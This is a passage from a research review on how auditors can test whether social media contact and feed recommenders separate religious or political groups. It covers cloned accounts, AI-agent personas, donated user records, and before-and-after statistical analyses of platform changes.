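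The simulation did not include suggestions of new contacts, feedback over time or posts from strangers, so its figures do not apply directly to people recommenders, but they are a reason for caution about accounts with few contacts. The partisan accounts in the 2024 audit of X followed 14 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. That audit is therefore probably a better guide to what new users see than to what established users see. Duskin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching their accounts' network sizes to those of real followers.

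### Cloned accounts with a shared history

Even well-matched accounts develop different histories as the platform shows them different things. An auditor who then changes how one account behaves cannot easily separate the effect of that change from the effect of the different histories. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, addressed this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that TikTok's app sent to the company's servers as one account watched and skipped videos, then sent equivalent data on behalf of new accounts. TikTok's servers therefore received the same viewing history for every new account, though none of them had watched anything.

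The researchers first checked that cloning worked. They trained an account by watching cooking videos, cloned it four times, and looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account, without sending any signal that might alter the selection. The clones had far more cooking videos lined up than three new accounts, and were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

Auditors can use cloned accounts to test what would have happened if the same user had acted differently. In one test, clones that kept watching cooking videos received 30.5% cooking content over the next 200 videos. Clones that skipped such videos received 16%, and those that marked them "Not Interested" received 4.75%. Kaplan and colleagues then compared skipping with "Not Interested" five times for each of three topics. "Not Interested" reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping did in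 ten of the 15 runs. The other five showed no significant difference, so an auditor who had run the test only once could have reached either conclusion.

A similar experiment on people recommenders would be valuable because it would measure the feedback loop that short randomised trials miss. An auditor could create two accounts with the same history, have one accept a suggested contact from another religious or political group and the other ignore it, and compare whom the platform suggests next. This would be harder to carry out. Kaplan and colleagues copied only a record of videos watched in the main feed, and could not copy searches. An auditor cannot simply replay a friendship for a second account, because the other person has to agree to it. Follows would be easier to duplicate, though each cloned account would then appear in the follower lists of real people.

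### AI agents as test users

A fixed script makes accounts comparable but also makes them behave unlike people. One solution is to let a language model decide how each account responds. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses one to predict how a user with a given interest and stance would react to each video.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such audit so far, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. They based the accounts on 14 personas, each with a political outlook and demographic details drawn from US survey and census data. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and chose whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

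Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions, in four groups of 20. One group showed X the persona's own details. In each of the others, the researchers changed one thing that X could observe or infer: age through the date of birth, gender through the display name, or location through the internet address. The effect of a trait for a given persona is

effect = average outcome with the trait changed − average outcome with the original trait

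The persona's instructions stay the same when its stated age goes up, so it does not start behaving like an older person. Real users' behaviour changes with age, so an auditor studying them cannot easily separate the platform's response to age from its response to behaviour.

Averaged over all personas, the traits made little difference. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after Morosini and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But when they tested each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 12 or 13 expected by chance, and broader tests confirmed that the effects differed between personas. A change that increased one type of content for some personas reduced it for others.

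This matters for detecting engineered isolation, because an operator might target only one community. If a hidden rule cut cross-group exposure by ten points for one of 14 personas and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.7 points. But an auditor who searches hundreds of combinations will find some suspicious results by chance. About half of the 26 significant effects may be false alarms, and the data do not show which ones. The sensible next step is to retest only the suspicious effect, using new accounts for the persona that showed it.

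Morosini and colleagues also compared X's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed of the same accounts. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning personas 22% more right-leaning content and no significant increase in left-leaning content. Ye and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw more of their own side, but the two results may be compatible because the audits used different comparisons. A left-leaning account can see more left-leaning authors than a balanced account does and still see more right-leaning content than it would in chronological order. The audits also covered different weeks and used accounts that behaved differently, which may also explain part of the difference in results.

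Agents on a live platform, like the simulated users in other studies, may exaggerate political homophily. If the model's bias is the same in every account with a given persona, it should largely cancel out when the auditor compares those accounts with each other. The bias still affects estimates of how much right-leaning or left-leaning content a feed contains, because the agents' likes and follows helped produce that feed.

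The agents could follow people, but the published results cover posts, not the contacts X suggested. An audit of suggestions could use the same design, giving the agents display names typical of two ethnic or religious groups and logging every account in the suggestion panel. Its main weakness would be that the test accounts are new. A recommender that relies on shared contacts has little information about an account with few ties, so it may give more weight to a name or location than it would for someone with 500 friends. Auditors could use records from real users to check whether any difference persists in established networks.

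## Records donated by real users

Real users have friends and years of activity, which test accounts lack. In data donation, users give researchers records of what a platform showed them. To audit a people recommender, researchers would want to know which accounts the platform suggested to each donor, in what order, and which ones the donor ignored. Few donated records include all of this, because most donation tools were built to study news, advertising or political posts.

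### What each route records

EU data protection law requires platforms to give users a copy of their data on request. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers can ask participants to request their copy and share it. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compares the downloads that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube offered in late 2024. All three listed the user's connections, but the paper's inventory of the downloads has no category for suggested contacts. The inventory does not cover every file, so auditors should check an actual download before ruling out this method.

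Downloads contain more information about posts. Instagram's files list the author of each post viewed and the time, but don't identify the post, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Instagram "Download your information" for posts/videos you've viewed*. This omission would hinder a study of misinformation, but the author matters more than the post in a study of who comes across whom. TikTok's files link to each video without naming its author, so researchers have to look the author up.

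Karnam and colleagues also ran test accounts and compared their own logs with the downloads. TikTok's records were complete, including likes, whereas Mosnar and colleagues had found most of their accounts' likes missing. Auditors therefore need to recheck the downloads when they run their own study. Instagram's download left out everything the accounts had watched in Reels, its short-video feed. Real users' Instagram viewing histories mostly covered about 6 or 13 days, and many TikTok histories covered about 180 or 455 days. If one group of donors received longer histories, an auditor who counted outsiders without adjusting for length could wrongly conclude that this group met more of them.

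Browser extensions read the page while the donor is using it. They can log suggestions, including ignored ones, and their order, but only if programmed to. The extension in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) recorded the tweets that appeared on screen and whether the user liked, shared or commented on them. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a newer extension that works on sites including LinkedIn, Instagram, Bluesky and X, and can record accounts as well as posts on at least some of them. However, *Data Donation on Social Media* (Garimella, 2025) points out that desktop extensions miss the many people who use social media only on their phones.

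Screen capture can show whom a platform suggested to a donor, even if the donor never responded. The donor records the phone's screen, or an app takes a picture every few seconds, and software then extracts the names. If the suggestion panel was on the screen, the images also show the order of the names. However, they may include private messages, and an app that takes pictures at intervals misses any panel the donor scrolls past between them.

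In a monitored panel, people agree to keep tracking software running, usually for a reward. Members of YouGov Pulse, a panel described in *Exposed* (2025), stop earning points if the app stops running. Software that logs only web addresses can show that someone opened Facebook, but not whom Facebook suggested. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) describes a more thorough tool called Robin, which members of an established survey panel installed in their browsers. It copied the data passing between the browser and the internet, which could include a whole list of suggestions, even those too far down the page for the user to see.

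| Route | Contact suggestions | Ignored suggestions | Rank order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data download | Not in the inventory for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube | Not in the inventory | Not in the inventory |
| Browser extension | If programmed to log them | If programmed to log them | If programmed to log it |
| Screen capture | If on screen when captured | If on screen when captured | For the part captured |
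| Panel logging web addresses | No | No | No |
| Panel copying web traffic | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Gizmodo's "People You May Know Inspector"

One donation tool recorded contact suggestions. Kashmir Hill and Surya Mattu, journalists at Gizmodo, built the "People You May Know Inspector" to study how Facebook chose whom to suggest, and released it publicly in January 2018. Users installed it on a Mac and entered their Facebook login. Every six hours it checked their suggestions and saved them on their own computer, so they could see who had appeared, when and how often. The saved records included suggestions that users ignored, but Gizmodo's descriptions do not mention the order of the list.

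The journalists found that some people received no suggestions. The panel never appeared for one of their editors, Tom Scocca. He appeared in a colleague's suggestions only once, while people the colleagues did not seem to know appeared day after day for months. An auditor should therefore count a lack of suggestions as a result instead of discarding the donor. Recruiting people from both groups would also help, because Facebook might suggest Ben to Ana but never Ana to Ben.

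The tool also led one of the journalists to a relative she had not known about. The journalist's father had once met the relative's husband and had his phone number, but Gizmodo reported that neither man used Facebook. A former employee suggested that Facebook might have found the connection through data brokers, but the company denied using data brokers' information for this feature. The log was proof that Facebook had made the suggestion, but it did not include the reason.

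Volunteers then used the tool to test whether looking at someone's profile makes the visitor appear in that person's list of suggestions. They found that it did not, according to Gizmodo. Auditors could study feedback the same way, by asking donors to accept or ignore particular suggestions and recording what Facebook shows them next. They would have to make sure the tool itself did not affect the results. If Facebook learns from ignored suggestions, as VK does, a program that opens the list four times a day might look like a user who keeps rejecting the same people.

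Facebook contacted Gizmodo the day after the tool's release. It said the tool broke its terms by asking users for their passwords, and told the journalists to shut it down and delete the data. They could do neither, because the code was public and the data were on users' computers. Facebook then gave them a week to remove the tool from GitHub, where the code was hosted. Its concern about passwords was reasonable, since people who get used to entering them elsewhere are easier to defraud. But Facebook still objected after Gizmodo changed the tool to use Facebook's login page. Its head of platform policy wrote that "we don't allow accessing or collecting data from Facebook using automated means".

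Facebook stopped pursuing the matter in March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, and the tool stayed online. The last recorded update to its public code, Gizmodo's *pymk-inspector* (2017), was in January 2023, so it may not work on Facebook today.

Other donation projects have met similar resistance. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* describes an extension from the news organisation ProPublica, launched in September 2017, that let people share the ads Facebook showed them. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that Facebook blocked the tool in January 2019. Garimella also mentions researchers at New York University who lost access even though users had given permission.

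In August 2018, lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to exempt public-interest journalism and research from its rules against automated data collection. The lawyers knew of no case in which Facebook had sued a journalist or researcher for breaking its terms, but it had told several to stop their projects. The threat alone can discourage this work, and Gizmodo's journalists worried about losing their accounts or being sued. The rules also protect users from data theft, so Facebook's objections don't show that it was secretly isolating users, but they make it risky to plan an audit that needs months of records.

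### What Twitter selected from the accounts people followed

Larger donation audits have recorded posts instead of suggestions. For Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, volunteers installed an extension that saved the tweets displayed on their desktop screens. The main analysis covers 463 people who used Twitter in March and early April 2023. The researchers also collected what many of the accounts these people followed had posted, so they could compare what Twitter showed with what it could have shown. If F is everyone a user follows and G is a group within F, the amplification of G is

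a(G) = [(shown_G / posted_G) / (shown_F / posted_F) − 1] × 100%

For example, if Ana saw 10% of all tweets from the accounts she follows but 15% of those from accounts in her own group, her group's amplification would be 50%.

Bouchaud and colleagues divided Twitter into communities based on who followed whom. When they allowed small communities, 4.1% of the accounts that participants followed were in the participant's own community, and Twitter amplified these accounts' tweets by 100% (95% confidence interval 44% to 175%). With larger communities, the share was 10.8% and the amplification was 41% (18% to 68%).

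These percentages can make the effect sound larger than it was. If the accounts in a participant's own community had posted as often as the others, doubling their exposure would have raised their share of the tweets shown from 4.1% to 8.2%. With larger communities, that share would have risen from 10.8% to about 15%. Most tweets from followed accounts would still have come from outside the participant's community.

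Twitter amplified like-minded accounts by 21% for the 92 left and centre-left participants and reduced the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 31%. For the 33 centre-right participants, it reduced the visibility of like-minded accounts by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%. The 88% estimate is very imprecise (31% to 168%) because the group was so small. There were too few far-right participants to analyse.

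About 37% of the tweets in participants' timelines came from accounts they did not follow. These accounts were more politically varied than the ones participants followed. The amplification measure excludes these tweets, although users are most likely to come across someone new through them.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' habits. It compares the tweets shown with everything that followed accounts posted over two weeks, but three-quarters of the tweets shown were less than 12 hours old. If people in Ana's community tend to be online when she is, even a chronological feed would show her a larger share of their tweets than of other people's. Twitter's engineers had openly said that detecting communities was important to their recommendations, so the result fits by-product separation better than a covert plan.

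### Two feeds for the same person

Collecting a person's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment prevents the time they are online from skewing the comparison. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, using data collected in February 2023 from US Twitter users recruited through a crowd-work site. A browser extension saved the top tweets in each participant's algorithmic feed while hiding the page, and the researchers requested the chronological feed from Twitter at the same time.

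In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (December 2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reused these data to study which accounts gained visibility. About 77% of the 806 participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each right-leaning participant with a demographically similar left-leaning one, which left 376 people. They linked two participants if a feed showed both of them the same account. They then calculated partisan assortativity, which is 0 if the links are unrelated to party and 1 if they only join people on the same side.

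| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan assortativity | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Centralisation (concentration on the most widely shown accounts) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Different accounts shown | about 22,900 | about 11,800 |
| Participants shown Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |

The algorithmic feed was less divided by party than the chronological feed, which is based on people's own follows. This agrees with what Duskin and colleagues found for "Who to Follow". Some of the fall in assortativity probably came from both sides seeing the same few celebrities, so it does not mean that ordinary Democrats and Republicans were meeting. Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 179 participants, and this alone links 23% of all possible pairs, compared with 6% in the chronological feed.

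Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among participants of every party. They appeared in Democrats' algorithmic feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts those participants followed. Efstratiou and colleagues then examined which characteristics were associated with gaining visibility among the 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. Accounts that stirred up conflict gained more, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Once the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics, leaning right no longer made a difference, though left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones.

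This does not settle whether Twitter favoured the right. Musk interacted with right-leaning accounts about twice as often as expected by chance. If the ranking rewarded accounts close to him, it could have favoured the right that way, and adjusting for his attention would remove that bias from the estimate. Musk may also have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular. Efstratiou and colleagues therefore do not present their results as causal.

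A more recent study collected the algorithmic and followed-account feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to match users' stated values, while the algorithm favoured posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the algorithm disproportionately, so people who argued with a post were shown more like it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

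So more exposure to the other side may not lead to more ties with it. If people mostly meet opponents in arguments, they may block them instead of following them. X may also have changed since. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had cut recommendations of such content by an order of magnitude after the results came out, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026).

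### How many donors an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform gives one religious group more in-group suggestions than another, and the true shares are 75% and 70%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent suggestions needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 1,250. At 50 suggestions per donor, 25 donors per group might seem to be enough. But suggestions to one person are not independent, because they come from the same ego network.

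Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of suggestions per donor and ρ is the correlation between suggestions to the same donor. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, and the audit needs about 147 donors per group. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that donors' own in-group shares typically differ from the average by about 14 percentage points. The correlation could easily be higher in practice, so the auditor should estimate it in a pilot.

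| Suggestions per donor | Donors per group if ρ = 0.1 | Donors per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 237 | 462 |
| 50 | 147 | 392 |
| 500 | 127 | 376 |

Collecting ten times as many suggestions from each donor reduces the number of donors needed by only about 20 per group at the lower correlation, so recruiting more people is usually the better use of effort. Repeated appearances add even less, because a person who stays in someone's list for 30 days would appear in the Inspector's log 120 times but would still be one suggestion.

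Efstratiou and colleagues' matched sample had 188 participants on each side, which would be enough for this example if the correlation were 0.1 but not if it were 0.3. A general panel would be little help in finding a rule aimed at a small community. If the community made up 1% of users, a representative panel of 463 people would include about five of its members. Auditors who suspect such a rule need to recruit within that community.

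### Who donates, and whose data they give away

Donors choose to take part, so they may differ from other users. Bouchaud and colleagues recruited people through news coverage and advertisements on Twitter, and offered each a report on the political diversity of their feed. The offer probably appealed most to people who already worried about echo chambers. The accounts donors followed did not differ significantly in their politics from those followed by a random sample of French users, but donors could still use Twitter differently.

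Audits of engineered isolation may attract an even less typical group. People who believe a platform is suppressing them have a strong reason to volunteer, while members of a persecuted minority may be afraid to hand over a list of people they might know. Paying donors or matching them on age and politics helps only partly, because neither makes frightened people willing to take part.

Donated suggestions also reveal information about people who never agreed to take part. If Ana donates a list that names Ben, the auditor has to work out his religion or politics to classify him. The suggestion itself can also be sensitive. Gizmodo reported that Facebook had recommended a doctor's patients to one another, so one patient's donated list could expose other patients.

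Audits can reduce this risk in several ways. The Inspector kept everything on the user's computer, and Karnam and colleagues' donation website removed identifying details before storing anything. Garimella's tool for WhatsApp replaces names with codes and blurs faces. For an audit of suggestions, a program on Ana's computer could classify each person as "in-group" or "out-group" and send only that label, the date and the person's position in the list, but nobody could then check whether it had classified Ben correctly.

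Platforms can also remove too much information from the records. In the pilot described in Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), Meta tells researchers whether a consenting user followed a post's author, but withholds the identity of other users. Without some indication of each author's group, researchers cannot tell whether a post came from outside the user's own group.

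### Why real histories make causes harder to isolate

Suppose 80% of the people suggested to Ana in her donated records are from her own group, while 60% of those suggested to Ben are from his. The platform may be treating the two groups differently, but the gap could also arise because Ana uploaded her address book, accepted more in-group suggestions in the past or blocked several people from Ben's group. Auditors can rule out such differences by giving scripted accounts identical histories, which they can't do with real users.

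Researchers can compare a user's algorithmic feed with their chronological one, but the chronological feed depends on whom the user follows. If years of "Who to Follow" suggestions had made that network more partisan, researchers using this comparison would attribute the added partisanship to the user's own choices.

Suggestions have no chronological version. Auditors can create some variation with an extension, which can change a page's content and appearance once the user gives permission (*Reranking Social Media Feeds*, 2024). An extension could randomly reorder Ana's suggestions to measure how much their position matters, but it could not show whom a different recommender would have suggested.

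Another possible baseline is the set of people the platform could have suggested. With access to enough friend lists, an auditor could find all of Ana's friends of friends with, say, five shared contacts. If Facebook suggested 30% of those in her own group and 10% of those outside it, the number of shared contacts could not explain the gap. But the gap could still reflect a difference in how likely Ana was to accept them, or uploaded phone numbers the auditor could not see. The auditor would also need the friend lists of people who had not donated anything.

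## Statistical traces in the network

Donated records come only from volunteers and rarely show whom the platform could have suggested instead. Auditors can also look for traces that a platform's decisions leave across a whole network. They can test for breaks in time, which are sudden changes in how ties form on the day a platform changes its software. They can also test for clusters, which are parts of the network where unusually many accounts have restricted visibility. Auditors can run both tests without the platform's cooperation, as long as they can collect the public data.

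### Before and after a known date

When a platform changes its recommender on a known date, auditors can measure any sudden jump in new ties with what economists call a regression discontinuity design. In its simplest form, the auditor fits one straight line to the days before the change and another to the days after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t × D) + ε

Y is the outcome on a given day, such as the number of new ties, and t is the number of days since the change, negative beforehand. D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. β₁ is the slope before the change, β₃ is how much the slope changes afterward, and ε is daily noise. The estimated effect is β₂, the gap between the two lines on the day of the change. This estimate is correct only if the old trend would have continued without the change, and it applies only to the days around the change.

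An auditor interested in separation could use the in-group share of new ties as the outcome. If a platform moved from World 1 to World 3 overnight, this share would jump from 75% to 90%, so β₂ would be 15 percentage points. The odds that a new tie is in-group would rise from 3 to 9. If the ratio of the acceptance rates has had no time to change, the exposure odds must have tripled. The auditor would not know whether they rose from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 6, but would know that the platform had started showing people more of their own group.

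This reasoning fails if the new software also affects acceptance. For example, a panel that starts naming shared contacts would probably make users more willing to accept people they share contacts with.

### "People You May Know" in New Orleans

In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer applied the method to Facebook's launch of "People You May Know" on 26 March 2008. Other researchers had already collected friendships, many with dates, from visible profiles in Facebook's New Orleans network, and estimated that they had reached 52% of its users.

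Before the launch, these users formed an average of 314 new ties a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimated the jump with several models, mostly local ones, which give more weight to days near the one they are estimating. The bandwidth sets how quickly that weight falls for more distant days.

| Model | Jump in daily new ties | Increase over 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-order polynomial | 356 | 113% |
| Local, bandwidth 25 | 319 | 102% |
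| Local, bandwidth 50 | 278 | 89% |
| Local, bandwidth 75 | 228 | 73% |
| Local, bandwidth 100 | 201 | 64% |

Every model finds a large jump, but the largest estimate is nearly twice the smallest. The local estimates shrink as the bandwidth widens, which might mean that the launch set off a burst of new ties that then subsided. This fits an earlier analysis of the same data by Zignani and colleagues, who found that about 60% of the increase came from ties that could have formed more than six months earlier, and 20% from ties that could have formed more than a year earlier. The panel seems to have given these people an opportunity to connect that they had lacked or overlooked.

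The new ties also joined people with more contacts in common. Each new tie creates one triangle for every contact the two people already share, and the average number of triangles per new tie jumped by 3.85, or 64%, from 6.03 to about ten. One would expect this from a recommender that relies on shared contacts.

About 41% of the entries had no date. Malik and Pfeffer assumed that these ties already existed when the data began and gave them the earliest date available. Their counts imply that many ties appeared both with and without a date, which does not fit that assumption well. Missing dates make the daily totals less reliable, but they would create a false break only if they suddenly became rarer around the launch, and nothing suggests that they did.

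To check whether their method also found breaks on days when nothing had happened, Malik and Pfeffer repeated the test for every other date in the data, as if the launch had taken place then. For triangles per tie, the method found breaks on only seven consecutive days, from two days before the real launch to four days after it. For daily ties, it found breaks on many ordinary days when the bandwidth was very narrow or very wide, so Malik and Pfeffer reported only bandwidths that had performed well. The polynomial model did badly on this check, so its estimate of 356 deserves the least confidence. None of the models fully accounted for how busy days tend to follow one another, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

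The analysis did not cover race, religion or politics, so it cannot show whether the panel brought groups together or moved them apart. The rise in shared contacts does not answer this question, because recommending friends of friends can have either effect in simulations. To find out, an auditor would need to know each person's group as well as the date of each tie.

### A break that nobody could explain

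Malik and Pfeffer's second case was Netflix, which had released several years of film ratings for a competition. On or around 12 March 2004, the average rating rose by about 0.12 from about 3.44, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they tested other dates, they found breaks only on 10, 11 and 13 March. This could reflect noise or a change that Netflix introduced over several days.

Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the competition, had noticed the jump earlier and considered three explanations. Netflix might have become better at recommending films that people liked, it might have changed the wording attached to its star ratings, or new users might have been more generous. He ruled out new users because people who had rated films before the jump also gave higher ratings after it. Better recommendations could explain a gradual improvement but not the whole jump, so he suspected the wording.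 Malik and Pfeffer found no public record of any change at that time, and Netflix did not respond when they asked.

An undisclosed change to a people recommender would look much the same from outside. An auditor might establish that cross-group ties fell on a particular day without learning whether the company had changed its ranking, blocked a spam network or altered how it recorded ties. Even a documented change on the right date may be a coincidence. The New Orleans data contain a second break in July 2008, when a redesign of Facebook's site coincided with a spike in posts on users' walls. If "People You May Know" had arrived that week, its effect would have been hard to separate from the redesign's.

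### Estimating who the added ties were

Su and colleagues had better records of Twitter's launch of "Who to Follow" because one of them worked at the company. Twitter introduced the panel over about a week from 30 July 2010. They left out that week and compared the four weeks on either side. New ties rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained after they adjusted for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week.

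The mix of new ties changed less than their number. The share that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the share that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%. Such small shifts can hide a large difference, because most new ties after the launch would have formed anyway. If N₀ and N₁ are the daily numbers of new ties before and after, and S₀ and S₁ are the shares with some characteristic, the share among the added ties is

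S_added = (N₁S₁ − N₀S₀) / (N₁ − N₀)

By this calculation, people returned about 27% of the added follows, compared with 38% before the launch. The same formula can measure separation between groups. If the in-group share of all new ties had risen from 75% to 78%, about 91% of the added ties would have been in-group. The calculation assumes that users still formed all the ties they would have formed without the panel. It is also sensitive to rounding in the published figures, so an auditor should use exact counts.

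Su and colleagues also found that the launch helped popular accounts most. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, and most others roughly 15% faster. A recommender based on friends of friends suggests people roughly in proportion to how many followers they have, so it increases everyone's follower count by a similar percentage. But very popular accounts had been growing by only 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for accounts with a few hundred followers. Adding 0.05 percentage points to both rates would speed up growth by half for the very popular accounts and by a sixth for the smaller ones. In data from 2015, users were also more than three times as likely as average to follow the most popular accounts when Twitter suggested them.

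If most popular accounts belong to one group, a recommender of this kind could direct everyone's new follows towards that group, and an auditor could mistake this for favouritism. Su and colleagues warn that their estimates are short-term, since some of the added ties would probably have formed later without the panel. They doubt that anyone could accurately measure the panel's effect over several years, because so much else on Twitter changed.

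### A dispute over email contacts

*Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) looked for long-term effects by comparing places instead of days. When people joined Facebook in 2010, they could import their email contacts and connect at once with those who already had accounts. That November, Google stopped Facebook from automatically importing Gmail contacts because Facebook would not share its data in return. Yahoo and Hotmail users could still import theirs. This difference lasted until April 2012, when Facebook replaced the feature with algorithmic suggestions.

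During those 17 months, two Gmail users were therefore less likely to find each other on Facebook. Suppose Gmail was popular in Ana's county and in counties unlike hers, but not in similar ones. New users in her county would have had more trouble connecting with people in the dissimilar counties, so the county's friendships should have shifted towards similar ones. If Gmail was instead popular in the similar counties, friendships should have shifted towards the dissimilar ones.

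The economists scored each pair of US counties for similarity on 12 characteristics, including race, education, income and voting. They then measured the online homophily of county i as

H_i = Σ π_ij × similarity_ij

where π_ij is the share of county i's Facebook friendships that are with county j, leaving out friendships within the county. To estimate how popular each email service was, they used Google searches for its name.

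Counties where the dispute should have favoured ties to similar places had higher homophily in 2016. An increase of one standard deviation in this expected effect was associated with an increase of 0.31 standard deviations in homophily, and the estimate for 2020 was almost the same. The economists repeated the analysis with email popularity from the 18 months before the dispute, when Facebook treated all the services alike. They found no significant relationship, as they would expect if the dispute was the cause.

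The evidence from Enikolopov and colleagues is less direct than an observed change in friendships would be, because Facebook friendship data for pairs of counties do not exist for the years before 2016. Their estimate fell from 0.75 to 0.36 when they adjusted for basic demographic and political differences between counties. It changed little with further adjustments, but an unmeasured difference could still explain part of it. The measure compares whole counties, so it does not show whether individual users' friends became more like them.

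If the estimate is right, a temporary obstacle shaped friendships for at least eight years after it disappeared. The companies were fighting over data, and there is no sign that either cared which counties' residents became friends, so an auditor should not treat a long-lasting divide as evidence of intent. The source of a divide may also be hard to trace. A study of Facebook's recommender alone would have missed the cause of this one, which was in Google's rules.

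### Australia's choice of feeds

Australia may soon provide a new test. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The government plans to use its new powers to make platforms offer a choice of default feed. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users, who can keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026).

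*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as a possible way to test reactions to chronological defaults. The plan moves in that direction, but users will choose, and their choice may not produce a chronological feed. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the option limits which accounts supply the posts but doesn't fix their order. The details are also unsettled. The draft bill did not mention the feed choice directly, according to *Digital duty of care*, a September note from the law firm Mallesons. The firm expected the choice to come through ministerial rules. The government was still consulting on those rules when the Act passed, and it has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law.

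Once the rules apply, auditors could compare new follows in Australia before and after the notifications, and do the same in a country without such rules. If cross-group follows changed in both countries at once, the cause would more likely be a news event or a global software update than the law.

Auditors should compare everyone who was offered the choice of a following feed with everyone who was not. Comparing Australians who pick that feed with those who keep recommendations would be misleading, since people who dislike algorithms may also choose their contacts differently. The measured effect of the offer will be smaller than the effect on those who switch. If 20% of Australians switched and the in-group share of their new ties moved by 10 percentage points, the national figure would move by only 2 points.

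The effect on existing ties could be smaller still. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed mostly kept following the accounts they had already found. The published plans concern feeds, so platforms might not change their contact suggestions. Other duties under the Act could start at the same time, which would make any break harder to interpret. There could be a second break, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. If cross-group follows shifted when the choice began and shifted back when it ended, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

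### Changes that leave no break

A platform can avoid leaving a break in the data by introducing a change slowly. Suppose a new recommender raises the in-group share of new ties by 15 percentage points, but the company extends it to a few more users each day for 300 days. The share then rises by 0.05 points a day. If an auditor observes 1,000 new ties daily, chance alone typically moves each day's measured share about 1.4 points from its expected value, so no single day stands out. The auditor would see a steady rise over most of a year, but so would an auditor of a platform where the cause was a divisive election campaign or feedback from an old recommender's own results.

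Engineers often introduce features gradually to reduce risk, as Malik and Pfeffer note, so a slow rollout is not suspicious in itself. An auditor who knew that a company was releasing a feature in some countries before others could use the rollout to compare places that had the feature with places that did not have it yet.

Rules in force since a platform opened leave no break either, because there is no earlier period for comparison. The effect of a rule aimed at one small community could also be too small to see in the platform-wide average. Finding no break is therefore weak evidence that a platform has done nothing.

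### Looking for restricted accounts on Twitter

Clusters can reveal restrictions that have no known starting date. In July 2018 Twitter published a post titled "Setting the record straight on shadow banning", in which it denied the practice and described some visibility problems as bugs that it had dealt with. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested whether bugs were a plausible explanation. In April 2020 they ran a program on 86 machines that checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three kinds of restriction:

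- Twitter leaves the account out of the suggestions it offers while someone types a name.
- Twitter leaves the account out of search results, even for its exact name.
- Twitter replaces the account's tweets with a notice that they are unavailable.

They counted an account as restricted if it had at least one of these. The first type affects the search box, not "Who to Follow", but it still makes people harder to come across. The program could not detect demotion in the feed, so the true number of accounts with reduced visibility may have been higher.

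Le Merrer and colleagues collected accounts in ego networks. For each network, they started from one account, found up to 33 others it had interacted with through replies or retweets, and did the same for each of those, which gave at most 1 + 33 + 33² = 1,123 accounts. Some starting accounts were random, and others were suspected bots, famous accounts or members of the French parliament.

| Starting accounts | Restricted accounts in their ego networks |
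|---|---|
| Random | 2.34% |
| Suspected bots | 1.97% |
| Famous | 0.74% |
| French members of parliament | 0.50% |

Some raw counts differ between the paper's text and its tables, but these percentages are consistent with the tables. The random accounts were less typical than the name suggests, because all of them dated from before late 2015 and the researchers had to drop 93% of those they drew after finding no recent interactions.

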